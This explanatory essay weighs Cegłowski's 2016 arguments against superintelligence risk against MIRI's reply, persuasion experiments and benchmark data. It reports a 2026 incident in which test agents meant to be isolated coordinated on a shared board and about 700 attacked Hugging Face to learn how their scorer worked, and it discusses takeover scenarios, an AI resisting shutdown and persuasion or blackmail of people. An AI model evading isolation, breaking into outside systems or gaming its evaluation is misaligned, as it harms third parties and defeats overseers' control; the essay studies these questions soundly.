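# Maciej Cegłowski's eleven "inside view" arguments against superintelligence risk

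## The 2016 essay, the argument it attacks and its critics

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every domain that matters. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the idea in his 2014 book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. He argued that such a machine could quickly follow the first human-level AI, and could end human life unless its builders had given it the right goals beforehand. Many people in computing found this persuasive, but others thought it absurd, and Maciej Cegłowski argued their side in a much-discussed talk.

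Cegłowski, born in Warsaw in 1975, is a Polish-American web developer and social critic in San Francisco. He owns and runs Pinboard, a paid bookmarking service, and is known for conference talks criticizing the technology industry and the surveillance that funds much of the web. He gave this 45-minute talk at Web Camp Zagreb on 29 October 2016 and put the text on his personal site, Idle Words, as *Superintelligence* (2016), subtitled "The Idea That Eats Smart People".

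Cegłowski begins with the atomic bomb. In 1945 it occurred to someone that the first test might set the atmosphere on fire. Two nitrogen nuclei forced together hard enough make magnesium and an alpha particle and release 17.7 million electronvolts. If each reaction set off another, the fire would not stop. Physicists at Los Alamos did the calculation and found a satisfactory margin of safety. Cegłowski points out that they could trust the answer because the laws of nuclear reactions were straightforward and fairly well understood. He then turns to a second possible runaway, a machine that passes human intelligence in a very short time. He thinks this one is poorly understood, and that the study of the mind is about as advanced as alchemy was in the seventeenth century.

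### The six premises

In the Idle Words text Cegłowski sets out what he takes Bostrom's case to need:

1. Thinking minds exist. People have them, so a mind is possible in principle.
2. The brain is an ordinary, though extraordinarily complicated, arrangement of matter. With enough knowledge and technology, engineers could copy its structure and reproduce its behaviour in electronics.
3. Many kinds of mind are possible, and no physical law caps intelligence at the human level. Evolution made the cheetah but had no direct path to the motorcycle; it had to make human beings first, who then built one. Minds far better than ours may lie out of evolution's reach in the same way, and within reach of engineers.
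4. Computer hardware can still become smaller and faster by several orders of magnitude before physics stops it.
5. An AI works at the speed of electronics, in microseconds where a brain takes hours. It could redesign itself and move into the new design without learning everything again at a human pace.
6. Whatever goals an AI has, it will want to improve itself, and the improved version will improve itself further. The name for this is recursive self-improvement.

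In the argument the essay attacks, a few steps lead from today's computers to disaster. Engineers make computers smarter until one matches a human. That machine can then design its successor without human help, as fast as its hardware allows. AI-risk writers use the term "hard takeoff" for a rise from roughly human level to superintelligence in days or weeks. The rise stops only at some natural limit, which may be far above human level. By then the machine understands people well enough to persuade them to give it factories, made-to-order DNA or an internet connection.

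Cegłowski parodies the argument with a story in which a team builds a robot to tell jokes and goes home for the weekend. While they are away, the robot keeps improving its ability to improve itself, and on Monday it tells the researchers a joke so funny that they die laughing. The rest of humanity then dies the same way, although the robot bears no one any ill will and only wants to be funny.

The six premises on Cegłowski's list lead to an extremely capable machine but give no particular reason to fear it. The robot in the parody is deadly because of a further assumption, that an AI's values will not resemble human values unless somebody builds them in. Cegłowski mentions "weird, alien goals" in passing under self-improvement, but he properly introduces the assumption only after the list, along with the paperclip maximizer. This is an imagined AI whose only final goal is to make as many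 paperclips as possible, and which uses people for the iron in their blood. The assumption rests on what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If the thesis is right, safety depends on what Cegłowski calls a "moral fixed point", a set of decent values that stays the same through thousands of rounds of self-redesign.

Cegłowski accepts several of the argument's premises. He calls the existence of minds a "simple observation". He says that for most of us the brain being ordinary matter is "an easy premise to accept", though he allows that the physicist Roger Penrose and the very religious would object. He sees no prior reason to think that humans are anywhere near the limit of intelligence, and he agrees that computers have a long way to go before they meet a physical barrier. His tone changes with machine speed, which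 he presents as something "you have to believe", and again with self-improvement, which he calls the "most unabashedly American premise" and illustrates with the motivational speaker Tony Robbins. The dispute is therefore mainly over how fast an AI could improve, whether it would care to, what it would want, and how much its intelligence would help it.

### The visitors at the door

Before making his arguments, Cegłowski distinguishes two ways to judge a strange but persuasive claim. In his example, people in funny robes come to your door and tell you that a UFO will visit Earth in two years and that humanity must get ready. If you take the inside view, you judge their arguments on the merits, asking how they learned about the UFO and why it is coming. After an hour, they might convince you completely. If you take the outside view, you ignore the content of their arguments and look at the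 form and context. The visitors wear beads, live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and you know from all your experience that this is a cult.

He connects this with an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander on "epistemic learned helplessness". As a young man, Alexander read a series of crank histories and believed each one, then believed each rebuttal. When he saw that the histories contradicted one another, he concluded that he could not trust his own sense of a good argument. Cegłowski recognises this susceptibility in himself, as late-night radio used to convince him while he drove home that a UFO was about to abduct him.

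The example is loaded, since the inside view is wrong in it. It also gives Cegłowski a fallback, because a listener who finds his objections on the merits weak can still turn to the other half of the talk, on the grandiosity and religious flavour of AI-risk belief. But a claim can be true whatever its believers are like, so the objections on the merits have to stand on their own.

Cegłowski calls his eleven inside-view arguments the arguments from wooly definitions (his spelling), Stephen Hawking's cat, Einstein's cat, emus, Slavic pessimism, complex motivations, actual AI, my roommate, brain surgery, childhood and Gilligan's Island, an American television comedy about castaways. The cats, emus and castaways are analogies about what intelligence can achieve against opponents or in isolation. The arguments from definitions, motivations and the roommate are conceptual and concern what intelligence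 is and what a mind would want. Those from Slavic pessimism, actual AI, brain surgery and childhood rest on observations of how people build software and how minds learn.

### Five questions to put to an objection

Cegłowski's stated target is "Bostrom-style superintelligence as a risk to humanity". An objection may address whether superintelligence can exist, whether it would arrive fast, whether it would have harmful goals, whether it could prevail over people, or whether it could be made safe. Success on one of these questions does not settle the others, and some carry more weight. Proof that superintelligence cannot exist would eliminate the risk, while proof that it would take forty years to develop would give people useful time but leave the risk in place.

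Readers often confuse these questions. In June 2026, a commenter on thoughtpeddler's (2026) thread *Superintelligence* on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, rejected several of the arguments as "not an argument against superintelligence". That description is accurate, but it doesn't weaken Cegłowski's case. The emu argument, for example, is meant to raise doubt about who would win, not to prove that a superintelligence is impossible.

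### Who answered, and from where

The fullest reply is MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, posted on 13 January 2017. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that works on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. It has a stake in the dispute because Cegłowski attacks its whole line of work. He also quotes a definition of ideal machine values by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders, and ridicules it with the remark "Now go write the code".

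MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* credits the reply to Matthew Graves, who had just joined as a staff writer, and calls it his first piece for the institute's blog. A June 2026 copy of the post has the byline Matthew Gray. On his *User:Vaniver* page at LessWrong, a forum that discusses AI risk, Graves describes himself as a former data scientist and a former doctoral student in operations research, the mathematics of decisions. Cegłowski is a web developer, so neither man could settle much by his professional standing.

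Graves counts eleven arguments from the inside view and eleven from the outside view, and replies to all twenty-two. He gives the outside-view arguments little weight. He observes that many people have wrongly believed they could fly, but anyone who bet against the Wright brothers on that record lost money, and physics and engineering were the better guide. If appearances do count, he thinks they favor his side, and he names Stuart Russell, Geoffrey Hinton, Shane Legg and Ilya Sutskever among the AI researchers who lend it respectability. But the same MIRI newsletter quotes a contrary view from the JASON group, which had advised the US Department of Defense that claims of existential threats from AI "seem at best uninformed".

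Graves applauds Cegłowski for laying out Bostrom's full argument well, but corrects one point. In Cegłowski's version, every AI will want to improve itself. Bostrom's claim, as MIRI restates it, is that self-improvement, if feasible, is a useful subgoal for many goals. That makes it an instrumental goal, which an agent pursues because it helps to reach another goal. The clearest example is staying switched on. An AI will achieve more of almost anything it wants if it keeps running, so it has a reason to prevent a shutdown even if nobody programmed it to protect itself.

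Graves treats the slip as a minor point, but it matters more than that because different evidence counts against the two versions. One brilliant but lazy person, such as the roommate Cegłowski describes later, refutes the claim that every intelligent agent wants to improve itself, but doesn't count against the claim that self-improvement would serve most goals an agent might have.

Near the end Graves does something rare in this debate and states what would move him. He would be "much more sympathetic" to Cegłowski's arguments if he stopped believing any of these propositions:

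1. An agent's values are independent of its capability, so it can grow in power without growing in benevolence.
2. Other things being equal, more computational ability leads to more power.
3. Extra computing ability can help an AI to improve itself, and the gains can feed on one another so fast that each doubling takes something nearer to weeks than years.
4. Developers have strong commercial reasons to build agents that act on their own and come close to maximizing whatever objective their makers assign.
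5. Human empathy, moral reasoning and restraint depend partly on specialised features of the brain that general problem-solving can do without, so a general problem-solver without empathy would be easier to build than one with it.

He adds that the list is incomplete and that the two sides would have to work out a shared one. Most of the propositions concern what an AI would want and what people would have reason to build. The one about computation and power concerns whether an AI could prevail, and the one about doubling times concerns speed. None concerns whether superintelligence can exist, presumably because Cegłowski had already conceded so much on that point.

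Academic treatment has been briefer. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who works on AI safety, sorted objections to AI risk into six classes: priorities, technical matters, AI safety, ethics, bias and miscellaneous. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, names Cegłowski's list as one of four that he built on, along with Alan Turing's. He also gives web developers as an example of non-experts whose views on AI safety should carry less weight, and he dismisses eight of Cegłowski's arguments as "so weak they are not worth describing", adding that their names hint at their quality. Six of the eight are inside-view arguments, namely those from definitions, Einstein's cat, emus, Slavic pessimism, the roommate and Gilligan's Island. Judging arguments by their names and their author's profession is itself taking the outside view, and does not refute them.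 For refutations, Yampolskiy refers the reader to Graves and to an earlier reply by L. Cantor, dated 24 December 2016. He acknowledges that he would benefit if the field of AI safety flourished.

Yampolskiy also cites the essay for the view that safety research is impossible without a superintelligent AI to experiment on. The closest claim in the essay is a complaint, in its outside-view half, that AI risk can't be studied by experiment with current technology. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy's later survey, *AI Risk Skepticism* (2023), classifies doubts "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", which largely presumes that the doubts are wrong. They place the argument from actual AI under "We Are Unsure About Something, Thus Don't Worry" and quote Graves's paraphrase of it. They answer that some new development could produce a self-improving system at once, before anyone had a solution ready.

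Cegłowski also had admirers. On 23 December 2016 the novelist Cory Doctorow, in Boing Boing's *AI Alarmism* (2016), praised his "expert puncturing" of the case for alarm and said that Bostrom's book "palms a lot of cards". Doctorow had already written fiction and an essay on the Singularity, the supposed moment when machine progress outruns human understanding, and regarded belief in it as spiritual. The passages he reproduces come from the outside-view half of the talk, on astronomical numbers of future lives and on the promises of communism. Bjarnason, a web developer in Iceland, quotes the lines about religion from the same half in the note *Superintelligence* (2023) and calls the essay "Still accurate". Neither specifically discusses the inside-view arguments about cats or brain surgery.

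On Hacker News the essay drew 580 comments in December 2016 and 248 in November 2018, by a moderator's count, before thoughtpeddler opened another thread on 1 June 2026. The 2026 comments give an idea of how the essay reads ten years on. One reader called it a rare critique that understands the case for doom, but rejected its arguments one by one and said the argument from actual AI "didn't age well". Another found the Einstein's cat argument "hilariously bad". A defender often refers people to the essay when they talk about AI as if it were the God of Abraham. One commenter returned to the essay's opening example, the atomic bomb, and said that the physicists had hard numbers, while nobody has them for AI. The criticism is fair, because the example shows what kind of calculation it takes to rule out a runaway and Cegłowski has none for AI, though Bostrom has no calculation to establish a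 runaway either.

Cegłowski does not seem to have answered his critics. As of July 2026, the text on Idle Words had no postscript or reply.

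## Analogies about intelligence and power: cats, emus and castaways

In four of his arguments, Cegłowski grants that an AI might be far more intelligent than any person, but questions how much power that would give it. Bostrom's argument requires the machine to prevail over people who don't want it to. In Cegłowski's four stories, the more intelligent side can't get a cat into a box, loses a war to emus, or can't get off an island.

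### A mind on a server

In the first story Stephen Hawking, who is almost completely paralysed, wants to put his cat in its carrier. However well he understands the cat's behaviour, he can't make it go in if it doesn't want to. Cegłowski expects the objection that this is an unfair dig at a disabled man. He answers that an AI would start out in the same position, because it would have no body. It would sit on a server, he says, and "would have to talk to people to get what it wants".

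Hawking could have asked someone to put the cat in the carrier. Graves replied for MIRI that in a modern economy an internet connection is enough to get things done. An AI with one could trade shares, open an email account, hire staff, make phone calls with synthetic speech, rent computers and copy its own code onto them. To get a cat into a carrier, it could hire someone through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. The *Superintelligence FAQ*, an introduction to Bostrom's ideas from the same year as the talk, gives the example of Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous inventor of Bitcoin, who posted a design on an internet forum and ended up with a fortune in the billions.

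Some of these examples partly support the point, since hiring a freelancer involves talking to people. But an employer doesn't have to win the freelancer over, because the freelancer wants the fee and need not know what the job is for. And a program can place a trade or copy a file without anyone's agreement.

In July 2026, a large number of bodiless AI agents did reach a target in the outside world. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, to work on a test of hacking skill, and had meant to keep them isolated from one another. The evaluator METR sent two of its staff and a contractor to OpenAI's offices for six days to investigate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate on a shared message board and exchanged more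 than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

These agents did not first have to persuade a person to help them, so the first half of the argument from Hawking's cat looks wrong, at least for an AI with tools and a network. The incident doesn't establish much about lasting control, though. The break-in lasted a few days, the agents ran on OpenAI's computers throughout, and their activity fell away after many of the runs ended on 12 July, for reasons that METR could not determine.

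Cegłowski could still say that a careful developer would not give such a machine a connection. The *Superintelligence FAQ* considers an extreme case, an AI in an airtight chamber deep in a cave that can talk only to trained security experts, and concludes that it would be possibly safe but definitely useless. If the experts ask it for a cancer cure and then inject the result into millions of people, the AI has acted on the world despite its confinement. Developers in 2026 do nothing close to this, since they sell agents for their ability to act.

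### Whether a superior mind can read ours

Cegłowski's second reason for Hawking's failure is that a mind far enough above ours may be no more able to "think like a human" than we are to "think like a cat". Graves barely addresses this, although the usual takeover story depends on the machine understanding people.

Researchers have measured how well existing language models change people's minds, though none of these models is a superintelligence. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale, discussed it with a model for nine minutes on average, and rated it again. The models moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group. The researchers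 estimated that a model combining the most persuasive features studied would move opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed.

The way the models persuaded people matters more for Cegłowski's claim. The researchers gave some models information about the person they were talking to, such as that person's initial opinion and reasons for it, and in some versions age and party. This added less than half a point on average. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence helped far more, making it 27 per cent more persuasive than simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. About a fifth of the models' checkable claims were inaccurate.

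A contest with skilled humans supports the same conclusion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recorded 18,978 conversations in which models or people tried to persuade strangers by text. The people included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, were paid to research them beforehand and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than these debaters did. Forty-three of them then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but they still lost by 4.1 points.

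Slowing the machine down did close the gap. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. The advantage seems to have come from the volume of claims, with no sign that the AI understood the listener more deeply. To that extent Cegłowski's doubt survives, but it supports his conclusion less than he needs, because a machine that can persuade people without understanding them well isn't held back by that limitation.

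Changing people's opinions is also easier than getting them to act, which a mind without hands would need to do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), 14,779 people in the UK talked to models about real petitions and could then sign with their names and email addresses. A conversation raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other, mostly among people who were already sympathetic. The models that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. In the contest with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues also gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate some of it to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

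These are small favours from people whom the researchers paid to sit through the conversation, and the effects wear off. When the same team followed up with its participants five to ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. Four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither side's effect on giving was detectable. Persuasiveness also doesn't seem to rise steeply with model size. In the 2025 study, the estimated gain from ten times as much training computation was about 1.6 points, although changes in later training could add more. None of this resembles the "hyperpersuasion" that Cegłowski jokes about elsewhere in the talk. But an AI that needs people to do physical tasks for it doesn't have to persuade as many of them as a political campaign does. It needs only a few to agree, and it can ask a very large number.

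The experiments used models that learned from human writing and are not enormously cleverer than the people they talk to, so they don't test the part of Cegłowski's claim that concerns a mind as far above us as we are above cats. Such a mind might lose touch with ours. But it would presumably still have access to everything its less capable predecessors had learned about people, including from human writing, whereas cats have left us no writing to learn from.

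The Hugging Face attack provides a small piece of evidence for Cegłowski on this point. Early on, the agents worked out a general way to produce the answers the test required. They didn't use it because they wrongly believed the scoring program would check how they had got the answers. Instead, they spent days on elaborate schemes to get round this check, which, as METR understands it, OpenAI had never put in place. Hundreds of capable agents working together had misjudged what the people running the test had done. But this mistake was a large part of why they attacked Hugging Face, so it didn't make them harmless.

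### Einstein, the tiger and the sedative

Cegłowski uses the example of Einstein's cat to argue that even an AI with a robot body might have trouble making us cooperate. Einstein, he says, was a burly, muscular man, but he would have to use force on an unwilling cat. Force has nothing to do with intelligence, and the cat "could do pretty well for itself".

Cat owners pointed out that they get cats into carriers all the time. Graves suggests operant conditioning, which means rewarding the animal step by step until it does what you want. In the June 2026 thread on Hacker News, one commenter said that a tiger can easily kill you, but you can drug its food and crate it once it passes out, a plan the tiger could never have conceived of. Another thought that zookeepers were cleverer still, because they spend months training the tiger to enter the crate for its dinner and then shut the door on the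 day of the move.

A defender of the essay replied that each of these methods is "a brute-force tactic". When asked what would not count as one, a second defender proposed learning to speak cat and reasoning with the animal until it went in willingly. The critics answered that cats have no language to learn.

This defence preserves the story but undermines its moral. Sedating a tiger takes pharmacology, planning and some knowledge of what tigers eat, so if that counts as brute force, brute force includes much of what intelligence is used for. The tiger's consent doesn't matter much either, because it ends up in the crate with or without it. Similarly, if people lost control of their future to an AI, it would matter little to them that the AI hadn't persuaded them.

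Graves also argues that people are easier to influence than cats, which seems to me a stronger point than the one about conditioning. We cooperate, and we act on abstract ideas and chains of reasoning, so somebody with only a text channel can persuade, hire or blackmail us.

The argument is still partly right. If Einstein were in a room with an angry cat and had only one minute and no equipment, his physics wouldn't help him. Intelligence helps when someone has the time and supplies to prepare. Moreover, no single genius built the pharmaceutical industry that makes the sedative, a point Cegłowski returns to with his castaways.

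### What happened at Campion

Cegłowski uses the emus to argue that even organised groups with modern weapons can lose to less intelligent creatures. In his telling, Australians in the 1930s decided to massacre their native emus to help struggling farmers, and sent troops in fast pickup trucks with machine guns mounted on the back. The emus avoided pitched battles, dispersed and disappeared into the landscape, and won a war "from which Australia has never recovered".

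The real operation was much smaller. In 1932 about 20,000 emus were eating the wheat around Campion in Western Australia, and ex-soldiers who farmed there asked the government for machine guns. The defence minister, Sir George Pearce, sent Major G. P. W. Meredith of the Royal Australian Artillery with two soldiers, two Lewis guns and 10,000 rounds of ammunition. Meredith's party was in the field from 2 November to 10 December, with a break. The birds did scatter into small groups, and a gun jammed during an ambush at a dam. The only basis for the fast-moving gun trucks is one attempt to mount a gun on a lorry, which couldn't catch the emus and bounced so badly that the gunner couldn't fire.

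Meredith reported 986 kills for 9,860 rounds, exactly ten rounds a bird, and claimed that another 2,500 emus had died of their wounds. Even if he was right about the wounded, most of the flock survived. Cegłowski therefore has the result roughly right, but "all their wiles and technology" overstates an effort by three men with two guns. The authorities did better when they relied on bounties instead, paying other people to solve the problem, as with Hawking's cat. Local hunters claimed 57,034 emus in six months of 1934, nearly sixty times Meredith's confirmed count, without any new weapon.

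Graves replies that repeated encounters favour the more intelligent and adaptive side. People once fought rats with clubs and cats, and now use traps, poison and birth control. Scientists can release male mosquitoes with a gene that makes them father only sons, who also father only sons, until too few females remain to sustain the population. Graves also points out that small differences in technology have often decided wars between human groups.

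There are still plenty of rats, and MIRI admits that human dominance over other species "isn't perfect". But many pests survive partly because nobody has tried very hard to eliminate them. A commenter on Hacker News remarked that Australia could probably kill every emu if it mattered enough, and that people often wipe out species by accident, when they want something that the species needs. Even deliberate extermination doesn't require a large campaign. Tasmania had a sizable population of its own emu subspecies, which settlers hunted as a pest without an army's help, and it was extinct by about 1865. The accidental extinctions are closer to what Bostrom fears, since the paperclip maximizer isn't hostile to people.

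The reply about repeated encounters has its own weakness, because it assumes the cleverer side gets to try again. Emus could not investigate Major Meredith or cut off his ammunition. People can examine a failed attack, fix the vulnerability and switch off the machine responsible. After the Hugging Face break-in, investigators were reading the agents' transcripts within weeks. If an AI's first serious attempt is clumsy and visible, people have a much better chance than the emus did. If the AI waits until it can succeed, or if developers deploy more capable systems faster than they fix the faults of the old ones, the AI has the advantage. The Emu War doesn't help us predict which of these will happen, and although it is good evidence that superior minds can bungle a small job, it is very poor evidence that they would fail at a large one.

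### The Professor and the server rack

In the last and most serious of the four analogies, Cegłowski complains that AI-risk writers treat intelligence as a property of individual minds, when it is spread across a whole civilization and its culture. The castaways of *Gilligan's Island* include the Professor, one of the great minds of their time, who makes a radio out of coconuts, but they can't build a boat. If you stranded Intel's best chip designers on a desert island, Cegłowski says, it would be centuries before they could make microchips again.

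Graves thinks this gets things backwards, because digital minds are unusually good at forming a society. He asks the reader to imagine a server farm with "an Einstein per blade" (a blade is a thin computer that slots into a rack), so that a single rack holds several villages of Einsteins. Adding another Einstein means copying code, with no hiring and no shortage of talent. When one learns something, the rest can learn it almost at once, and they all start with humanity's accumulated knowledge.

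This was speculation in 2017, but the agents in the July 2026 incident behaved much like Graves's villages, though not like Einsteins. One agent acted as coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often delegated parts of the work. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would give the group information. METR found that together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone. So Cegłowski is right that capability comes from groups, but he would be wrong to conclude from this that an AI must work alone.

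But a group of minds is only part of a civilization. Intel's designers on their island know how to design a chip, but they lack the factory, the mines, the pure chemicals, the power stations and the thousands of firms that make parts for the factory's machines. A million copies of the designers would lack the same things and need more food. Digital copies also need hardware to run on, so the villages of Einsteins depend from the start on the supply chain that the castaways are missing. A commenter on Hacker News objected that human brains started out on a savannah and eventually produced rockets. That's true, but it took the whole of history and most of prehistory, which supports Cegłowski's point.

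The better objection is that nobody plans to strand an AI. The *Superintelligence FAQ* considers a similar worry, that a lone human among lions gets "ripped to shreds" however clever he is, and answers that a superintelligence would have all of human civilization to work with. It could use existing factories and pay the people who run them. The castaway story is therefore a poor picture of an AI's circumstances, but the AI would need those people, at least until robots could do their work. An AI that thought ahead would have a strong reason not to destroy its own power supply. It might still do enormous harm short of that, or take control of the people who keep the power on, and an AI that didn't think ahead might destroy those people anyway.

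The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold a related view that has more standing in the current debate. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argued that the speed of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on what the models can do. They take AI seriously, comparing it to electricity and the internet, but think institutions still have to adopt a new capability before it changes much. An AI that could design a better chip factory in an afternoon would still need people to approve the site, pour the concrete and train the staff.

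This seems right for building things, and it counts against any scenario in which a machine acquires its own industrial base in a few days. It is much less reassuring about breaking things or taking them over. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used computers and networks that people had already built, and no institution had to adopt the agents first.

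## Conceptual arguments: what intelligence is and what an AI would want

In three of his other arguments, Cegłowski asks whether a highly intelligent machine would want anything ambitious, and whether "highly intelligent" is a clear enough idea to reason with.

### Wooly definitions

Cegłowski makes three complaints about the concept of intelligence. The first is that "general intelligence" can mean human-like reasoning, skill at designing AI, an understanding of human behaviour, fluency with language or accurate prediction, depending on the context. The second is that people treat intelligence like processor speed, and so assume that a clever enough mind could emulate any less clever one, however differently the two were built. The third is that we can define intelligence only by pointing at ourselves, so we don't know whether it is "a quantity that can be maximized". He suggests that human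 intelligence might be a trade-off, and that anything much smarter might be "crippled by existential despair" or spend all its time in contemplation.

Graves answers the narrower charge of equivocation, which means arguing that A implies B and B implies C while using B in two different senses. He agrees that a lot of bad futurism does this, but knows of no case where Bostrom does. He says that Bostrom's terms are vague, but that the argument still works if you replace the phrase "general intelligence" with a description of the abilities it refers to.

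Four years later, Müller and Cannon claimed to have found such a case. The mathematician Olle Häggström sets out their charge and tries to answer it in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). They argue that Bostrom's side uses "intelligence" to mean outdoing people in virtually every domain when it says that a superintelligence would escape human control, but only skill at achieving one's goals when it says that a superintelligence could have any goal at all. A machine with the broader kind of intelligence would also be better than us at ethics, and might see what is wrong with turning people into paperclips. Cegłowski's complaint about meanings therefore had some substance, but its force depends on whether understanding ethics would change what a machine wants.

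Cegłowski's complaint about emulation conflicts with a premise he has already accepted, that a brain can in principle be copied in electronics. A machine could predict a person by running such a copy, however alien its own mind was. Doing so would take a great deal of neuroscience and hardware, so he is right that intelligence alone doesn't guarantee this ability. But the persuasion experiments suggest that a machine can influence people without emulating them.

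Graves leaves the complaint about trade-offs largely unanswered. He argues instead that some problem-solving abilities are general. People who have more working memory or think faster do better at almost every demanding mental task. Human brains can also design submarines, particle accelerators and medicines, though they evolved to solve different problems and almost certainly have no separate module for marine engineering. This is good evidence that ability carries over from one subject to another. But all of his examples come from human brains, so they don't show what a mind far outside the human range would have to give up.

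### One scale for many tests

Hundreds of AI models have now taken overlapping sets of tests, providing evidence that nobody had in 2016. If being good at one kind of task made models worse at others, models that did well on some tests would do badly on the rest. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 tests ranked the models. The median correlation between pairs of tests was 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. It was nearly as high for tests of different kinds, such as mathematics and coding (0.68), as for tests of the same kind (0.79).

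Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, went further and put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale. They gave each model a capability C and each test a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumed that

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50 per cent. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score about 73 per cent, and a model two units above it about 88. On tests with more than 40 recorded scores, this one number per model accounted for 81 per cent of the variation on average. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI keeps up to date, uses the same method. *Messier* (2026), a collection of results with a different mix of tests, yields much the same ranking, with a correlation of 0.84 across 74 models.

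On these tests, models that are better at one thing are usually better at the others. This is evidence against a general trade-off between abilities, but it doesn't establish that intelligence is a single thing that engineers can increase. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, borrows a point from the debate over human IQ, that a factor which summarises correlated scores need not cause them. Developers design each model to improve on the last, so later models would tend to beat earlier ones at everything even if every skill had needed separate work. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI calls this the "contingent" explanation, and calls the alternative, that one underlying ability raises every score, the "deep" explanation. The scores would look roughly the same under either explanation.

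Models also show signs of specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better at coding than the scale predicted and worse on a test that involved images. Krakauer found that a single factor explained 92 per cent of the variation on four tests among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64 per cent once models trained for long reasoning arrived. The later figure is based on only four models, so it is at most a hint. The scale also lacks true units. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that the distance between two values depends on the assumptions of the statistical model, much as a rise in IQ from 115 to 130 need not be the same gain as one from 85 to 100. Cegłowski's remark that the smartest possible mind might be "sixty thousand times as smart" as a person has no clear meaning on such a scale.

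The trade-offs he describes affect a superintelligence's motives rather than its abilities. A despairing or contemplative superintelligence could still solve problems but would no longer care to. Test scores can't rule that out for future machines, although a model that didn't answer would score close to zero, and its developer would be unlikely to release it. His doubt about definitions thus becomes a doubt about motives, which he addresses directly in the argument from complex motivations.

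### Poems and paperclips

His target there is the orthogonality thesis. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) states it as the claim that almost any level of intelligence "could in principle be combined with" almost any final goal, where intelligence means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. Bostrom allows some exceptions, such as a very simple mind that might lack the memory for complicated motives, or a mind with an urgent wish to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long. He also notes that the thesis concerns what is logically possible and doesn't imply that giving a machine a particular goal would be easy.

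Cegłowski replies that complex minds "are likely to have complex motivations", and that this may be part of what being intelligent means. He cites the cartoon *Rick and Morty*, in which a robot asks what its purpose is, learns that it is passing the butter, and stares at its hands in despair. He thinks the paperclip maximizer would probably write poems about paperclips or argue about them online.

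Graves imagines an agent that is choosing between writing poetry and building a paperclip factory, and that judges each plan only by the expected number of paperclips. In an example with invented numbers, a poem has a 1 per cent chance of moving a reader to make 1,000 paperclips, for an expected 10, while the factory has a 60 per cent chance of working and making a billion, for an expected 600 million. The agent therefore builds the factory. A critic might prove that the poem is the nobler work, and the agent might understand the whole proof, but it would still build the factory because the proof doesn't change the expected number of paperclips from either plan.

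The same arithmetic gives the agent instrumental goals. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the neighbours will close the factory before it makes anything, and that the agent can prevent this by giving up a million paperclips. It can expect 540 million paperclips if it leaves the neighbours alone and 599 million if it stops them. It would stop them to get more paperclips, without disliking them or valuing survival for its own sake. More generally, Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that staying in operation, keeping one's present goals, thinking better and gaining technology and resources would all help with a very wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

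The example shows that a clever agent with a simple goal is a coherent idea, but not that anyone is likely to build one, because the agent's single-minded ranking by paperclips is an assumption. Bostrom's thesis is about what is possible "in principle" and Cegłowski's claim is about what is "likely", so both could be right.

Even if Cegłowski is right about what is likely, complexity is less reassuring than he suggests. An agent needs complex knowledge to run a factory but can use it for a simple end, as in Graves's example of a corporation that maximizes its present value. An agent's goals can also be complex without being humane. A gangster may care about family, honour, revenge and opera and still be very dangerous to the people around him. The AI that writes poetry about paperclips is harmless only if it is content with the computers it has, and its interest in poetry doesn't guarantee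 that.

### Whether a machine could think better of its goal

A deeper objection is that intelligence includes judging which goals are worth having. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) makes this case, and imagines agents that could question their assigned goals and refuse them. Intelligence can be defined that way, but the definition doesn't make a machine that plans superbly and never questions its goal any less dangerous. Bostrom says he needs no view on whether a person with absurd preferences is irrational, because a system can fail our standards of reason or morality and still be very powerful.

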